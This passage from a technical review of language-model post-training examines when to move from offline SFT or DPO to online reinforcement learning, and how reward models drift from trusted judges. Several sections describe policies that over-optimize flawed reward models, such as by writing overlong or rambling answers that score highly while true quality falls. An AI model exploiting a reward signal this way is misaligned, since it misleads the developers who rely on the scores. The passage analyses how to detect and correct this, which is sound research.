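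| CodeLlama 7B | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Some of the largest gains are hard to interpret because these were base models without any instruction training. The smallest one responded to prompts with irrelevant text until training taught it to write a function, so much of its rise from 0% to 48% may come from learning what kind of answer the test requires. Qwen 7B's gain is better evidence of improved programming, because the model already solved 64% of the problems before training and reached 79% after one epoch (one pass through the dataset).

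Anand and colleagues argue that human code is nearly on-policy for these models because they learned to write by predicting human code. They show that the models initially scored the next token in a submission almost as highly as their own first choice. But small differences per token multiply over a whole program, as they do in importance weights, so the model may still be very unlikely to write that particular program.

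Five of the six models lost most or all of their gains by the tenth epoch. Before they collapsed, the probabilities they gave to tokens in the dataset began to vary enormously. Very low learning rates kept this variation small but produced little improvement, so Anand and colleagues recommend monitoring the variation and stopping early. For Qwen 0.5B, the best result came at epoch 8 with a learning rate of $1\times10^{-5}$, epoch 5 with $2\times10^{-5}$, epoch 4 with $3\times10^{-5}$ and epoch 2 with $5\times10^{-5}$. The learning rate multiplied by the best epoch stays within a fairly narrow range, which resembles the timing rule that Song, Xu and colleagues found for collapse in asynchronous training.

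One likely cause is that the model keeps learning to avoid the same wrong programs. Training lowers their log-probability, which can keep falling without limit long after the model has stopped writing anything like them. For Qwen 7B, Anand and colleagues trace the collapse mainly to the growing distance between the model's preferred tokens and those in incorrect programs. They suggest adding new programs after each epoch, which improved performance in a brief trial.

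Lu and colleagues' loss uses a response's average token probability instead of its logarithm, so it pushes a wrong answer down less as the answer becomes unlikely. This might be why their offline run did not collapse. But they also used a learning rate at least ten times lower than the ones that worked for the code models, made about three passes over the data instead of ten, and trained on the model's own responses. Because of these differences, we can't attribute the run's stability to on-policy data alone.

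## Has offline training stopped improving the model?

Training on a fixed dataset eventually stops helping, and most of the code models that Anand and colleagues trained got worse. Under the plateau condition, a model trains offline until it no longer improves measurably, and then goes online. Experiments on the earlier move from SFT to reinforcement learning give this rule some support, because models that had finished learning from SFT usually ended up a little better. But in other experiments, a model that had improved for longer offline finished worse. A plateau in offline training also doesn't show that online training would do any better.

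### Measuring a plateau

To apply the condition, developers must choose a measure of quality $m$, a number of training steps $W$, and the smallest gain $\delta$ that would justify more offline training. The simplest version of the rule is to switch at step $t$ if the last $W$ steps raised $m$ by less than $\delta$ and by no more than sampling error could produce.

Suppose $m$ is a win rate $p$ against a fixed baseline, measured on $n$ prompts. Its standard error is

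$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score near 50%, the standard error is 2.2 points with 500 prompts and 0.5 points with 10,000. The rule compares the scores of two checkpoints, so if their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points with 500 prompts and 0.7 with 10,000.

Suppose the model really gains one point every $W$ steps. The later checkpoint will still score no higher than the earlier one about 38% of the time with 500 prompts, and about 8% of the time with 10,000. Each extra check is another chance of seeing a false plateau, so developers with a small test will tend to stop offline training too early.

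The trouble comes from the second half of the rule: the noisier the test, the more easily a real gain falls within sampling error. It is safer to ask for evidence that the gain is small:

$$(m_t-m_{t-W})+2\,\text{SE}_{\text{diff}}<\delta$$

A small test then delays the switch instead of hastening it, but this version needs many prompts. If the measured gain is zero and $\delta$ is one point, the standard error of the difference has to be below half a point, which requires 20,000 prompts when the errors are independent. Testing both checkpoints on the same prompts reduces this number, because a prompt that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If the two checkpoints get different verdicts on only 20% of the prompts, about 8,000 are enough.

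These figures don't include the variation between training runs, which a larger test can't reduce. Many training schedules also lower the learning rate towards zero, which flattens any curve even if the model could still learn more from the dataset.

### Which curve to watch

The DPO loss on held-out preference pairs is the curve that takes the least compute to track, since the model doesn't have to generate any text. But Lanchantin and colleagues point out that DPO has no theoretical guarantee about how much a lower loss raises the expected reward.

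The held-out loss can even rise while the ranking of every pair stays the same. Suppose a policy ranks 70% of the held-out pairs correctly, and the implicit scores of the two responses in each pair always differ by one point. The average loss is 0.61. If further training triples every difference, the loss rises to 0.95, because it increases more on the wrongly ranked pairs than it falls on the correctly ranked ones. The accuracy is still 70%, and neither the loss nor the accuracy measures whether the model now writes better responses. The training loss can also look flat while the probabilities are still moving, because a correctly ranked pair has a loss of only 0.05 when the scores differ by three points and 0.007 when they differ by five.

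Accuracy at ranking pairs is no better a guide, since Tang and colleagues found almost no correlation between it and win rate. The relevant measure is how the quality of the model's responses to held-out prompts changes during training. A mechanical check should score the responses where one exists, and otherwise the trusted judge should score them, with a correction for length. This requires some of the generation that offline training avoids, but only at the checkpoints developers choose to test.

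### Starting reinforcement learning at different points in SFT

The closest direct tests of the plateau condition concern the move from SFT to reinforcement learning. Their offline stage trains the model to imitate worked solutions, without comparing pairs of responses, so they don't test preference learning.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, note that developers had no formal guidance on when to make this move. They trained models on maths solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, saved checkpoints along the way, and started reinforcement learning from several of them. To describe how far SFT had got, they used the loss on 199 held-out solutions:

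- In the adaptive regime, the loss is still falling and has not yet come within 2% of the lowest value in the run.
- In the stable regime, it is within 2% of that value.
- In mild overfitting, it has risen again, but by less than 10%.
- In severe overfitting, it has risen by 10% or more.

They recommend starting reinforcement learning in the stable regime, which amounts to a plateau condition with a 2% threshold, though they also accept mild overfitting for some datasets. The table shows their test on Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on 55,000 solutions. Each reinforcement learning run lasted 200 steps, and the last column gives its best score.

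| SFT steps before reinforcement learning | Regime | Held-out loss | Score before (%) | Gain (points) | Best score after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adaptive | 0.67 | 59.8 | 14.7 | 74.5 |
| 172 | Adaptive | 0.44 | 75.7 | 3.1 | 78.8 |
| 1,720 | Stable | 0.39 | 78.6 | 1.2 | 79.8 |

The untuned model gained the most from reinforcement learning but started so far behind that it still finished last. The checkpoint from the stable regime finished first, as the rule predicts. However, the first 172 steps of SFT raised the final score by 4.3 points, while the next 1,548 steps added only 1.0 point and used nine times the compute. With about 2,157 test problems, a score near 80% has a standard error of 0.9 points, so the 1.0-point gain could be due to chance.

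The later SFT steps also improved the final model less than they improved the SFT checkpoint. Between steps 172 and 1,720, the score before reinforcement learning rose by 2.9 points, but the score after it rose by only 1.0. On these figures, reinforcement learning would have supplied about two-thirds of the late SFT gain anyway. Developers who keep training offline because the score is still rising may be spending compute on improvements that reinforcement learning would have produced.

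The evidence for waiting is stronger with a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. Its best score was 65.5% when reinforcement learning started in the adaptive regime and 70.4% when it started in the stable regime. Without any SFT, reinforcement learning raised the model's score only from 2.1% to 3.0%.

Ding and colleagues tested the most starting points with Qwen2.5-7B, using twelve checkpoints from an SFT run on 889,000 solutions. For each checkpoint, they fitted an S-shaped curve to its progress during reinforcement learning and estimated its ceiling, the score it would reach with unlimited compute. The model's own score stopped rising after about 5,400 SFT steps, and checkpoints from then on had estimated ceilings between 82.8% and 84.0%. Checkpoints between 720 and 1,800 steps had lower ceilings, between 80.1% and 81.0%. But the first checkpoint, at 360 steps, had a ceiling of 82.5%, almost as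 high as some of those after 5,400 steps, with only a fifteenth of the SFT compute needed to reach that point. The fitted curves typically differed from later measurements by about 0.9 points, so the broad advantage of longer SFT is credible, but the results are not precise enough to show when it is best to switch to reinforcement learning.

Continuing SFT for too long can also lower the ceiling. On a dataset of 102,000 easy problems, the ceiling dropped quickly once the model severely overfit. Developers can identify the point of lowest loss only after passing it, so they have to save checkpoints, train slightly too far, and go back.

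The SFT loss can serve as a guide where the DPO loss failed because it measures the probability the model assigns to a good solution, whereas the DPO loss measures only the difference between two responses. The main evidence for the SFT loss comes from comparing datasets, where a lower minimum loss went with a higher ceiling (correlation −0.92). This helps developers choose which solutions to train on, but offers little guidance on when to stop a run.

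All of these results are for mathematics, with solutions from one much stronger model. Long SFT on such solutions keeps teaching the model methods it might not find on its own. A model trained on a fixed set of preference pairs may stop improving much sooner.

### When the current score misleads

The plateau condition depends on a model's current score being a good guide to its value as a starting point. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, found cases where it wasn't. They invented thousands of biographies and used SFT to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model two skills: recalling facts from its training and reading new facts from the prompt. They then trained the model with GRPO on questions that required both skills, such as what job a person's business partner has when only the prompt names the partner.

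The group started GRPO from four SFT checkpoints.

| SFT steps | Training loss | Result after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | Poor |
| 2,000 | 0.16 | Much better |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | Best |
| 4,000 | 0.0004 | About the same |

Between the first and second checkpoints, the model's score on the combined questions before GRPO rose only moderately, while its score after GRPO rose sharply. A developer watching only the first score could easily have concluded that SFT was no longer achieving much. A developer watching the training loss would have wrongly concluded that SFT was still helping over the last thousand steps, because the loss fell by another factor of about 100 while the results of GRPO did not improve.

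How much a model gains from reinforcement learning can also depend more on what it has already learned than on its score. The group trained two other models directly on a small share of the combined questions, until they scored about as well as the model that had learned the separate skills. GRPO on the same questions hardly improved these two, but it raised the model with separate skills from 24% to 51% on the hardest questions, which involved a kind of relationship that had never appeared in its training questions. This evidence comes from artificial facts and models with at most 3 billion parameters, but it shows that two models that have plateaued at the same score may need different training next.

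*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) changed the SFT stage itself. Its method, PSFT, uses PPO's clipping, so training stops raising the probability of a token in the example once it is over 28% higher than under a recent copy of the model. The paper compared PSFT with ordinary SFT as preparation for the next stage.

| Model and measure | First stage | Score after first stage | Next stage | Score after next stage |
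|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, six maths tests | SFT | 48.0 | Reinforcement learning | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, six maths tests | PSFT | 47.0 | Reinforcement learning | 53.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, six maths tests | SFT | 36.8 | Reinforcement learning | 40.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, six maths tests | PSFT | 35.9 | Reinforcement learning | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, Arena-Hard | SFT | 17.9 | DPO | 26.5 |
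| Qwen3-4B-Base, Arena-Hard | PSFT, twice the steps | 17.4 | DPO | 30.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, Arena-Hard | PSFT | 11.4 | DPO | 36.4 |

For every model, the version with the lowest score after the first stage had the highest score after the second. The differences in mathematics are only about a point, but those on Arena-Hard are large. The last two rows fit the plateau condition worst. Doubling the length of PSFT raised the model's score from 11.4 to 17.4, so its curve had not flattened, but the score after DPO fell from 36.4 to 30.2. AlpacaEval gave the same order after DPO. A developer following the plateau condition would have chosen the longer run and got the worse model. The test covers one small model, and the second stage was DPO, so it doesn't show that online training would respond the same way.

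### Does waiting leave the policy too narrow?

Zhu and colleagues attribute their results to entropy, which dropped after each epoch of ordinary SFT but changed smoothly under PSFT. A model that is nearly certain of every token writes much the same response each time, which leaves reinforcement learning with few alternatives to compare. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how online training can make this worse, because a model that writes less varied responses also gets less varied training data, which makes the training more prone to collapse.

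This is a serious objection to waiting for a plateau, but the evidence is mixed. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, entropy fell by almost half between steps 3,000 and 4,000, yet GRPO worked just as well from the later checkpoint. Besides preserving entropy, PSFT left the model better at following precise instructions than ordinary SFT did. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 73% on IFEval after PSFT and 54% after ordinary SFT, so reinforcement learning may have started from a better model overall.

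Low entropy is ambiguous because a model can be certain when it has mastered a task as well as when it has memorised a few answers. For reinforcement learning, what matters more is whether its responses to a prompt still earn different rewards. Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior Injection*, put this into a formula. If a share $\alpha$ of the sampled responses to a prompt is correct, the effect of a GRPO update on that prompt is proportional to

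$$\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

This factor is 0.5 when half the responses are correct, 0.1 when one in a hundred is, and zero when all or none are. The formula assumes strictly on-policy training, a small learning rate and a weak KL penalty. The effect also depends on how far learning from one response carries over to others, so a prompt with mixed results isn't always useful.

A developer can estimate $\alpha$ before switching by sampling, say, eight responses to each prompt planned for the online stage and counting the prompts with mixed results. This tests readiness more directly than entropy does and takes far less compute than a full run.

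### Plateaus that going online won't fix

The same formula shows why a plateau may be a poor reason to switch to online training. If offline training has levelled off because the model already solves nearly all the prompts, reinforcement learning on those prompts will get little training signal either, and the developer needs harder prompts. If the model solves almost none of them, as with the untuned Llama-3.2-3B, it probably needs more SFT or easier prompts first.

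In one test, Ding and colleagues started reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B after 10,800 steps of SFT, well into the plateau. From that checkpoint, ordinary GRPO soon collapsed, but a version that filtered out prompts whose responses were all correct or all incorrect rose steadily to 78.1%, above the best SFT score of 76.9%.

The switch from offline to online training can be made separately for each prompt. UPT, one of the mixed methods that Ding and colleagues tested, uses SFT on prompts where the model's average reward is at or below a threshold and GRPO on the rest. With UPT, a Qwen model specialised in mathematics learned quickly, but the general Qwen2.5-7B did worse than with GRPO alone. These results don't show that switching prompt by prompt can reliably replace separate training stages.

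Noisy labels can also cause a plateau. Suppose judges prefer the better response in a pair 90% of the time, but data collection errors reverse one label in five. The better response is then labeled the winner only 74% of the time. The score difference that DPO learns falls from 2.2 points to about 1.0, and accuracy against the recorded labels levels off at 74% even if the policy ranks every pair correctly.

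Going online with a reward model trained on the same labels doesn't remove these mistakes. Random reversals weaken the training signal, and the policy can exploit consistent errors, such as a preference for long answers. Having careful judges relabel a few hundred pairs would show how common the mistakes are. If the online stage uses a mechanical answer check instead of a reward model, switching may well end the plateau, partly because the judgments are more accurate.

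### From DPO to online training

The timing experiments above vary the length of SFT. None of them starts online training from different points in a DPO run, so their results apply to DPO only by analogy.

The summarisation experiment by Swamy and colleagues comes closer. After one pass of offline DPO, a second offline pass still improved their model, but a round of online DPO improved it almost four times as much. A developer following the plateau condition would have continued offline, even though switching to online DPO was much better. The first offline pass does seem to have been worthwhile, since online DPO straight from the SFT model did less well, although that model also had less training in total. The experiment compared only two starting points for online DPO, so it can't show how much offline DPO would have been best.

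This result points to the main weakness of the plateau condition, which depends only on the offline curve. The choice should rest on whether the next unit of compute would improve the model more online than offline. Online training may already be the better choice while the offline curve is still rising, and it may be no better after the curve flattens.

Developers can compare offline and online training by copying a checkpoint and training one copy offline and the other online with equal compute. To find the best time to switch, they can repeat this from several DPO checkpoints, before and after the plateau, and have the trusted judge compare the finished models. Very short trials could be misleading. In the maths runs by Zhu and colleagues, the models prepared with PSFT started reinforcement learning behind those prepared with ordinary SFT and overtook them only later.

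## Does the reward model still agree with the judge it stands for?

Policies trained against a fixed reward model usually improve for a while and then get worse, even as their reward-model scores keep rising. Under the reward-divergence condition, developers act when these scores diverge from the trusted judge's verdicts. They need new judgments to detect the divergence, and can retrain the reward model on new judgments to correct it. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, the clearest test so far, Ye and Benton retrained their reward models on new judgments at regular intervals and recovered between 80% and 100% of the possible improvement. Without new judgments, they recovered 8% on one task and 39% on the other before the policy began to decline.

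### Why a reward model errs on new responses

A reward model learns from comparisons of responses that an earlier model wrote. As the policy changes, the reward model has to score responses unlike any in those comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) discusses several ways this can go wrong.

Random error in the reward model's scores makes the improvement smaller than it looks. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. A response that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point better than average. Moving towards higher-scoring responses still improves the policy, but by half as much as the scores suggest.

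A decline requires the reward model's errors to grow as the policy changes. Suppose the answers in the dataset run from 50 to 300 words and the longer ones are usually better. The reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, which works well within that range. A policy trained on its scores may then write 900 words where 200 would do, and the dataset has no comparisons with answers that long to correct the reward model. Gao and colleagues mention seeing very long answers like this in other experiments.

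More comparisons of the old responses may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that when a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, the best fit for one policy's responses generally isn't the best fit for another's. Training can therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons of old responses and unlimited reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also makes the reward model's mistakes more common, because it raises the probability of responses that the reward model overrates.

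### How far can a policy move before it gets worse?

Measuring the decline with human labels would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then used PPO without a KL penalty to train a policy against each one. The gold model scored each policy's responses at different stages of training.

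The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues found that this formula fitted the results of reinforcement learning well:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the initial policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its data. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) To find the peak, set the slope to zero:

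$$R'(d)=\alpha-\beta\ln d-\beta=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R(d^*)=\beta d^*$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, values chosen only for illustration, the policy is best at $d=4.48$, or about 20 nats.

| KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.48 | 1.79 |
| 36 | 6.00 | 1.70 |
| 64 | 8.00 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.18 | 0.00 |

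At 148 nats, the gain from training has fallen back to zero. Near the peak, however, the curve is almost flat. Between 10 and 36 nats, the gain is within 0.1 of its maximum, so stopping slightly early or late makes little difference. Because the gain changes so little there, a small sample of judgments won't show when the policy has passed the peak.

The position of the peak is hard to predict because it depends strongly on $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.35 would move the peak from 20 to 41 nats and make the maximum gain 2.24. Gao and colleagues found that $\beta$ shrank smoothly as reward models got larger, and that they could treat $\alpha$ as constant. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 they did little better than chance. The size of the policy mattered less, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at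 almost the same KL divergence.

A fixed limit on KL divergence is therefore a crude safeguard. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score peaked at a much lower KL divergence with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, than with PPO, so a limit that suits one method won't suit the other. Adding a KL penalty to PPO made the gold score level off sooner but didn't raise it at any given KL divergence. The penalty worked like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

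How much further can a policy go if developers collect more comparisons before training? Only a little, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They find that the largest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence. Moving further from the initial policy helps until $K$ reaches about $\log M$, and past that point the policy risks over-optimization. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, so the policy can move twice as far in nats, but the gain rises by only about 41%.

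To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The formula explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in the peak score. Growth in proportion to $\log M$ itself fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training a policy.

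Their theory also assumes that whoever chooses the pairs has no information about which responses are good. This assumption fails when the pairs come from a policy that has learned from earlier judgments. The limit therefore applies to collecting more comparisons chosen without that information, and comparisons of the trained policy's responses may do better.

### The same curve in DPO

DPO has the same problem even though it doesn't train a separate reward model, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts, using DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC. For each loss they tried seven strengths of the KL penalty, and they used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

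Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a weak penalty, they peaked after a quarter of one pass through the dataset, so offline training can start to lower win rates well before it has used all the data. The largest model was less prone to this decline, and with IPO its win rate hardly fell. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well as their formula, so the results support the general shape more than the exact formula.

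A developer using DPO also has no proxy score worth watching. With $\beta$ again as the strength of the KL penalty, the average of DPO's implicit score over the policy's own responses is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The average goes up whenever the policy moves further from the reference model, whether its responses get better or worse. Like Tang and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues found that accuracy at ranking pairs was only weakly related to the win rate, and the same was true of the loss once they compared models of the same size. Correcting the loss for response length changed the curve but didn't remove the decline.

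The decline in offline training probably occurs because the policy's new responses are never scored and the DPO loss leaves their probabilities largely unconstrained. In online training, by contrast, the policy learns to produce new responses that the reward model overrates. In both cases, detecting the decline requires judging the policy's current responses.

### How to measure the divergence

The most direct check is to plot the trusted judge's average score for the policy's responses to held-out prompts beside the reward model's average score. If the judge's score falls while the reward model's keeps rising, the policy is over-optimizing the reward model. This check doesn't require a theory of what went wrong, but it detects the problem only after the policy has got worse, and each use requires expensive judgments.

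Averages can also hide errors among the highest-scoring responses, which influence training most. So in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared the full distributions of scores from the reward model and the gold model. The distributions moved further apart as the policy's KL divergence became large, even in later rounds, when the average scores had come much closer together.

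Developers can also test how often the reward model picks the judge's winner in pairs of new responses. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chat models that developers repeatedly improved while people used them. The reward models agreed with about 55–60% of the preferences in later batches of "static" comparisons and 50–55% in later batches of "interactive" ones, where guessing would score 50%. Retraining on a new batch raised accuracy on that batch with little loss on older ones. Accuracy over all batches rose from 65% with the September 2024 reward model to 75% with the December 2024 one for static comparisons, and from 57% to 65% for interactive ones.

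However, a reward model's accuracy on new pairs can be low even if the model isn't outdated, because the pairs themselves may be harder to judge. As a policy improves, its two responses to a prompt may become so similar in quality that people can hardly choose between them. In the human data for Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), the share of pairs that annotators rated as nearly equal rose sharply over successive batches. If 40% of the new pairs are ties that the judge settles at random, even a perfect reward model will agree with the judge only 80% of the time. A fair test therefore also measures how often the same judge, or a second one, repeats the original verdict.

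Reinforcement learning depends most on whether the reward model and the judge agree on which responses to the same prompt are better than average. Ye and Benton measure this with the correlation of advantages. For several responses to each prompt, they subtract each grader's average score from its individual scores and compute the correlation between the two sets of differences. They then average the correlations over prompts. Comparing raw scores across prompts would be misleading, because both graders might give higher scores on the same easy prompts.

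They justify this measure with an approximation. If a small update changes each response's probability in proportion to its advantage under the reward model, $A_{\text{proxy}}$, the judge's average score changes by about

$$\Delta J\approx\eta\;\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{judge}}\,A_{\text{proxy}}\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the update and $R_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's score. A positive correlation therefore suggests that the next small update will help.

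A positive correlation between the reward model's scores and the judge's doesn't show that training will keep helping. Suppose the judge gives seven stories scores of 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70, and the reward model gives them the same scores. The judge gives an eighth, rambling story 30, but the reward model gives it 75. The correlation over the eight stories is still positive, at 0.23. Yet training will reinforce the rambling story more than any other, and such stories will become common. Ye and Benton saw the expert's score fall while the correlation was positive. Their approximation predicted improvement far too often, perhaps because faults such as incoherence and excessive length can make the score collapse suddenly. Measuring the correlation precisely also took around a thousand expert gradings.

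Disagreement among several reward models takes much less work to measure, since it requires no new judgments. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking this disagreement, changes in the score distribution, and responses that score unusually high but do poorly on independent checks. If several reward models trained on the same comparisons disagree about a response, at least one of them is wrong. But they may all have learned the same mistake, such as a preference for length, so agreement among them is weak evidence that the scores are right.

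Disagreement might also help decide which responses to send to the judge. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* reported large savings from choosing pairs this way. But Ye and Benton found that choosing the responses on which the grader's repeated scores varied most, or on which it differed most from the expert, worked no better than choosing at random.

### A tested rule for stopping

In the research-planning task described earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 is the expert for Claude Haiku 4.5. Ye and Benton also tested the reward-divergence condition on short stories of about 1,000 words. Qwen3-8B wrote the stories, a second copy of it graded them according to a prompt, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert.

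Training directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 gradings, raised those scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans. This improvement is called the performance gap, and every other result is reported as a share of it.

The procedure for graders that follow a prompt has five steps.

1. The current policy writes new responses, and the expert grades them and explains its grades.
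2. A strong model turns ten of these explanations into a scoring guide for the grader. It does this 10 or 20 times, and the three guides whose scores correlate best with the expert's together form the reward.
3. The policy trains against this reward for 50 steps.
4. The expert grades 100 of the policy's responses.
5. If the expert's average score has not fallen by as much as one standard deviation since the last checkpoint, the policy trains for another 50 steps. Otherwise the procedure returns to the first step and updates the grader.

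The paper doesn't specify which standard deviation it uses. If it is the uncertainty in the difference between the two averages, an unchanged policy would trigger an update at about 16% of checks. A slow decline could also go undetected for many checks, because each check compares the policy only with the previous checkpoint. Comparing it with the best checkpoint so far would catch the decline sooner.

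| Task | Grader | When Ye and Benton updated it | Share of the gap recovered | Expert gradings, compared with direct training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Original prompt | Never | 8% | Not reported |
| Stories | Scoring guides | When the expert's score fell | Up to 35% | About 50 times fewer |
| Stories | Fine-tuned, small batches | Every 500 steps | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Stories | Fine-tuned, large batches | Every 800 steps | 100% | 3 times fewer |
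| Research plans | Original prompt | Never | 39% | Not reported |
| Research plans | Scoring guides | When the expert's score fell | About 35% | About 30 times fewer |
| Research plans | Fine-tuned | Every 250 steps | 100% | 10 times fewer |

The runs with the original prompt had a stopping rule too. Ye and Benton checked the policy every 50 to 100 steps, stopped when the expert's score began to fall, and kept the previous checkpoint. The rows for the original prompt therefore show what stopping achieves without updating the grader.

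For research plans, updating the scoring guides worked no better than stopping. For stories, the guides did much better than the original prompt, but nearly all the gain came before the first update. After that, the expert's score didn't rise, even though the expert had explained its grades for the policy's latest responses. The rule detected the divergence, but the update that followed didn't repair it. Ye and Benton suggest that once a policy has trained against a grader, changing the grader's prompt can't correct the grader's judgment enough.

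Experts did most of their grading in these runs to check for over-optimization and choose among scoring guides. Skipping the checks would still have been risky, because two runs with identical data could start to over-optimize at quite different points.

### When a fixed schedule is enough

Fine-tuning the grader worked much better than rewriting its prompt. Ye and Benton trained it to reproduce the expert's written critiques and scores, then added new critiques and scores at fixed intervals without first checking whether the policy had got worse. In the cheapest story run, they trained the grader on 3,000 gradings at the start and 1,500 more after every 500 steps. They report that the exact interval made little difference as long as it was reasonable.

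The written critiques seem to have kept the grader in agreement with the expert for longer. When Ye and Benton trained a grader only on the expert's numerical scores, with as much data as the largest story run, each update brought the grader's scores back in line with the expert's, but the policy began to over-optimize within 200 steps. Most reward models learn only from scores or preferences, so updating them once every several hundred steps may be too slow.

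In another experiment, Ye and Benton retrained the original Qwen model using graders saved at different stages. Graders from the second and third rounds could recover the whole gap without further updates, but the grader that had seen only the original model's stories couldn't. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on stories close to the original model's, but after several hundred steps the later graders agreed better. This supports the idea that graders need judgments of the kinds of responses the policy will later write. But the later graders had also seen more gradings in total, which may explain part of their advantage.

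These results come from two tasks, with only one or two runs per method. Most importantly, the expert was a language model, Opus 4.1. Its scores for the same story varied by four or five points between gradings, but human experts may disagree in ways that a single model doesn't. A check that requires 100 gradings every 50 steps would also be much harder to arrange with people.

### What repeated rounds of judgments achieve

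Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect of refreshing the reward model. Suppose the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, each stage contributes $\frac{d}{k}\big(\alpha-\beta\ln\frac{d}{k}\big)$, and the total gain is

$$R_k(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d+\beta\ln k)$$

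In the example with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, a single reward model gives a gain of 1.79 at $d=4.48$. Refreshing it once, halfway through, raises the gain to 3.03. Each further refresh adds less, and going from three stages to four adds only about 0.5. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and they expected it to fail for very short stages.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with small models. The policy had 410 million parameters, most of the reward models had 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the judge. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, the judge compared the answers, and PPO then trained a policy for 6,000 steps against the new reward model. Over-optimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the improvement slowed after the third round.

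Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Training it on only the newest 1,000 comparisons worked less well, but much better than in the first round. The newest set was no larger than the first, so the improvement must have come from which responses the judge compared. Past about 200 nats, the first-round policy scored below zero, while policies trained in later rounds kept positive scores. Averaging several reward models, or their weights, did no better than using the latest one, although some of these combinations did relatively better when the reward models were larger.

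The starting point of each round also mattered, and restarting from the SFT model gave the most reliable results. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered, even with a better reward model. Its responses had probably become too uniform for further training to change them much. Ye and Benton also found over-optimization difficult to reverse. This difficulty is a strong reason to act early and to keep checkpoints from before the decline. Wolf and colleagues ran every round to its full length, but developers who want to continue from the latest policy should end each round before the judge's score falls.

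Large developers were regularly updating their reward models before researchers had studied the practice in this detail. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic updated its reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback. For *Llama 2*, Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and used newer versions of the chat model to write the responses. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six rounds in which the reward model was trained on all the comparisons available, while DPO used only the latest batches. Wolf and colleagues later found that using all the comparisons worked best for the reward model.

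### New judgments or more samples?

Once the reward model and the judge disagree, generating more responses for the same reward model to score makes the problem worse. Suppose one response in a thousand is a bad one to which the reward model gives its highest score. The chance of getting at least one such response is less than 1% in a group of 8 samples, about 6% in a group of 64, and 63% in a group of 1,000. Each time one appears, training makes it more likely, so the next batch will contain more of them. Using only on-policy responses does not prevent this.

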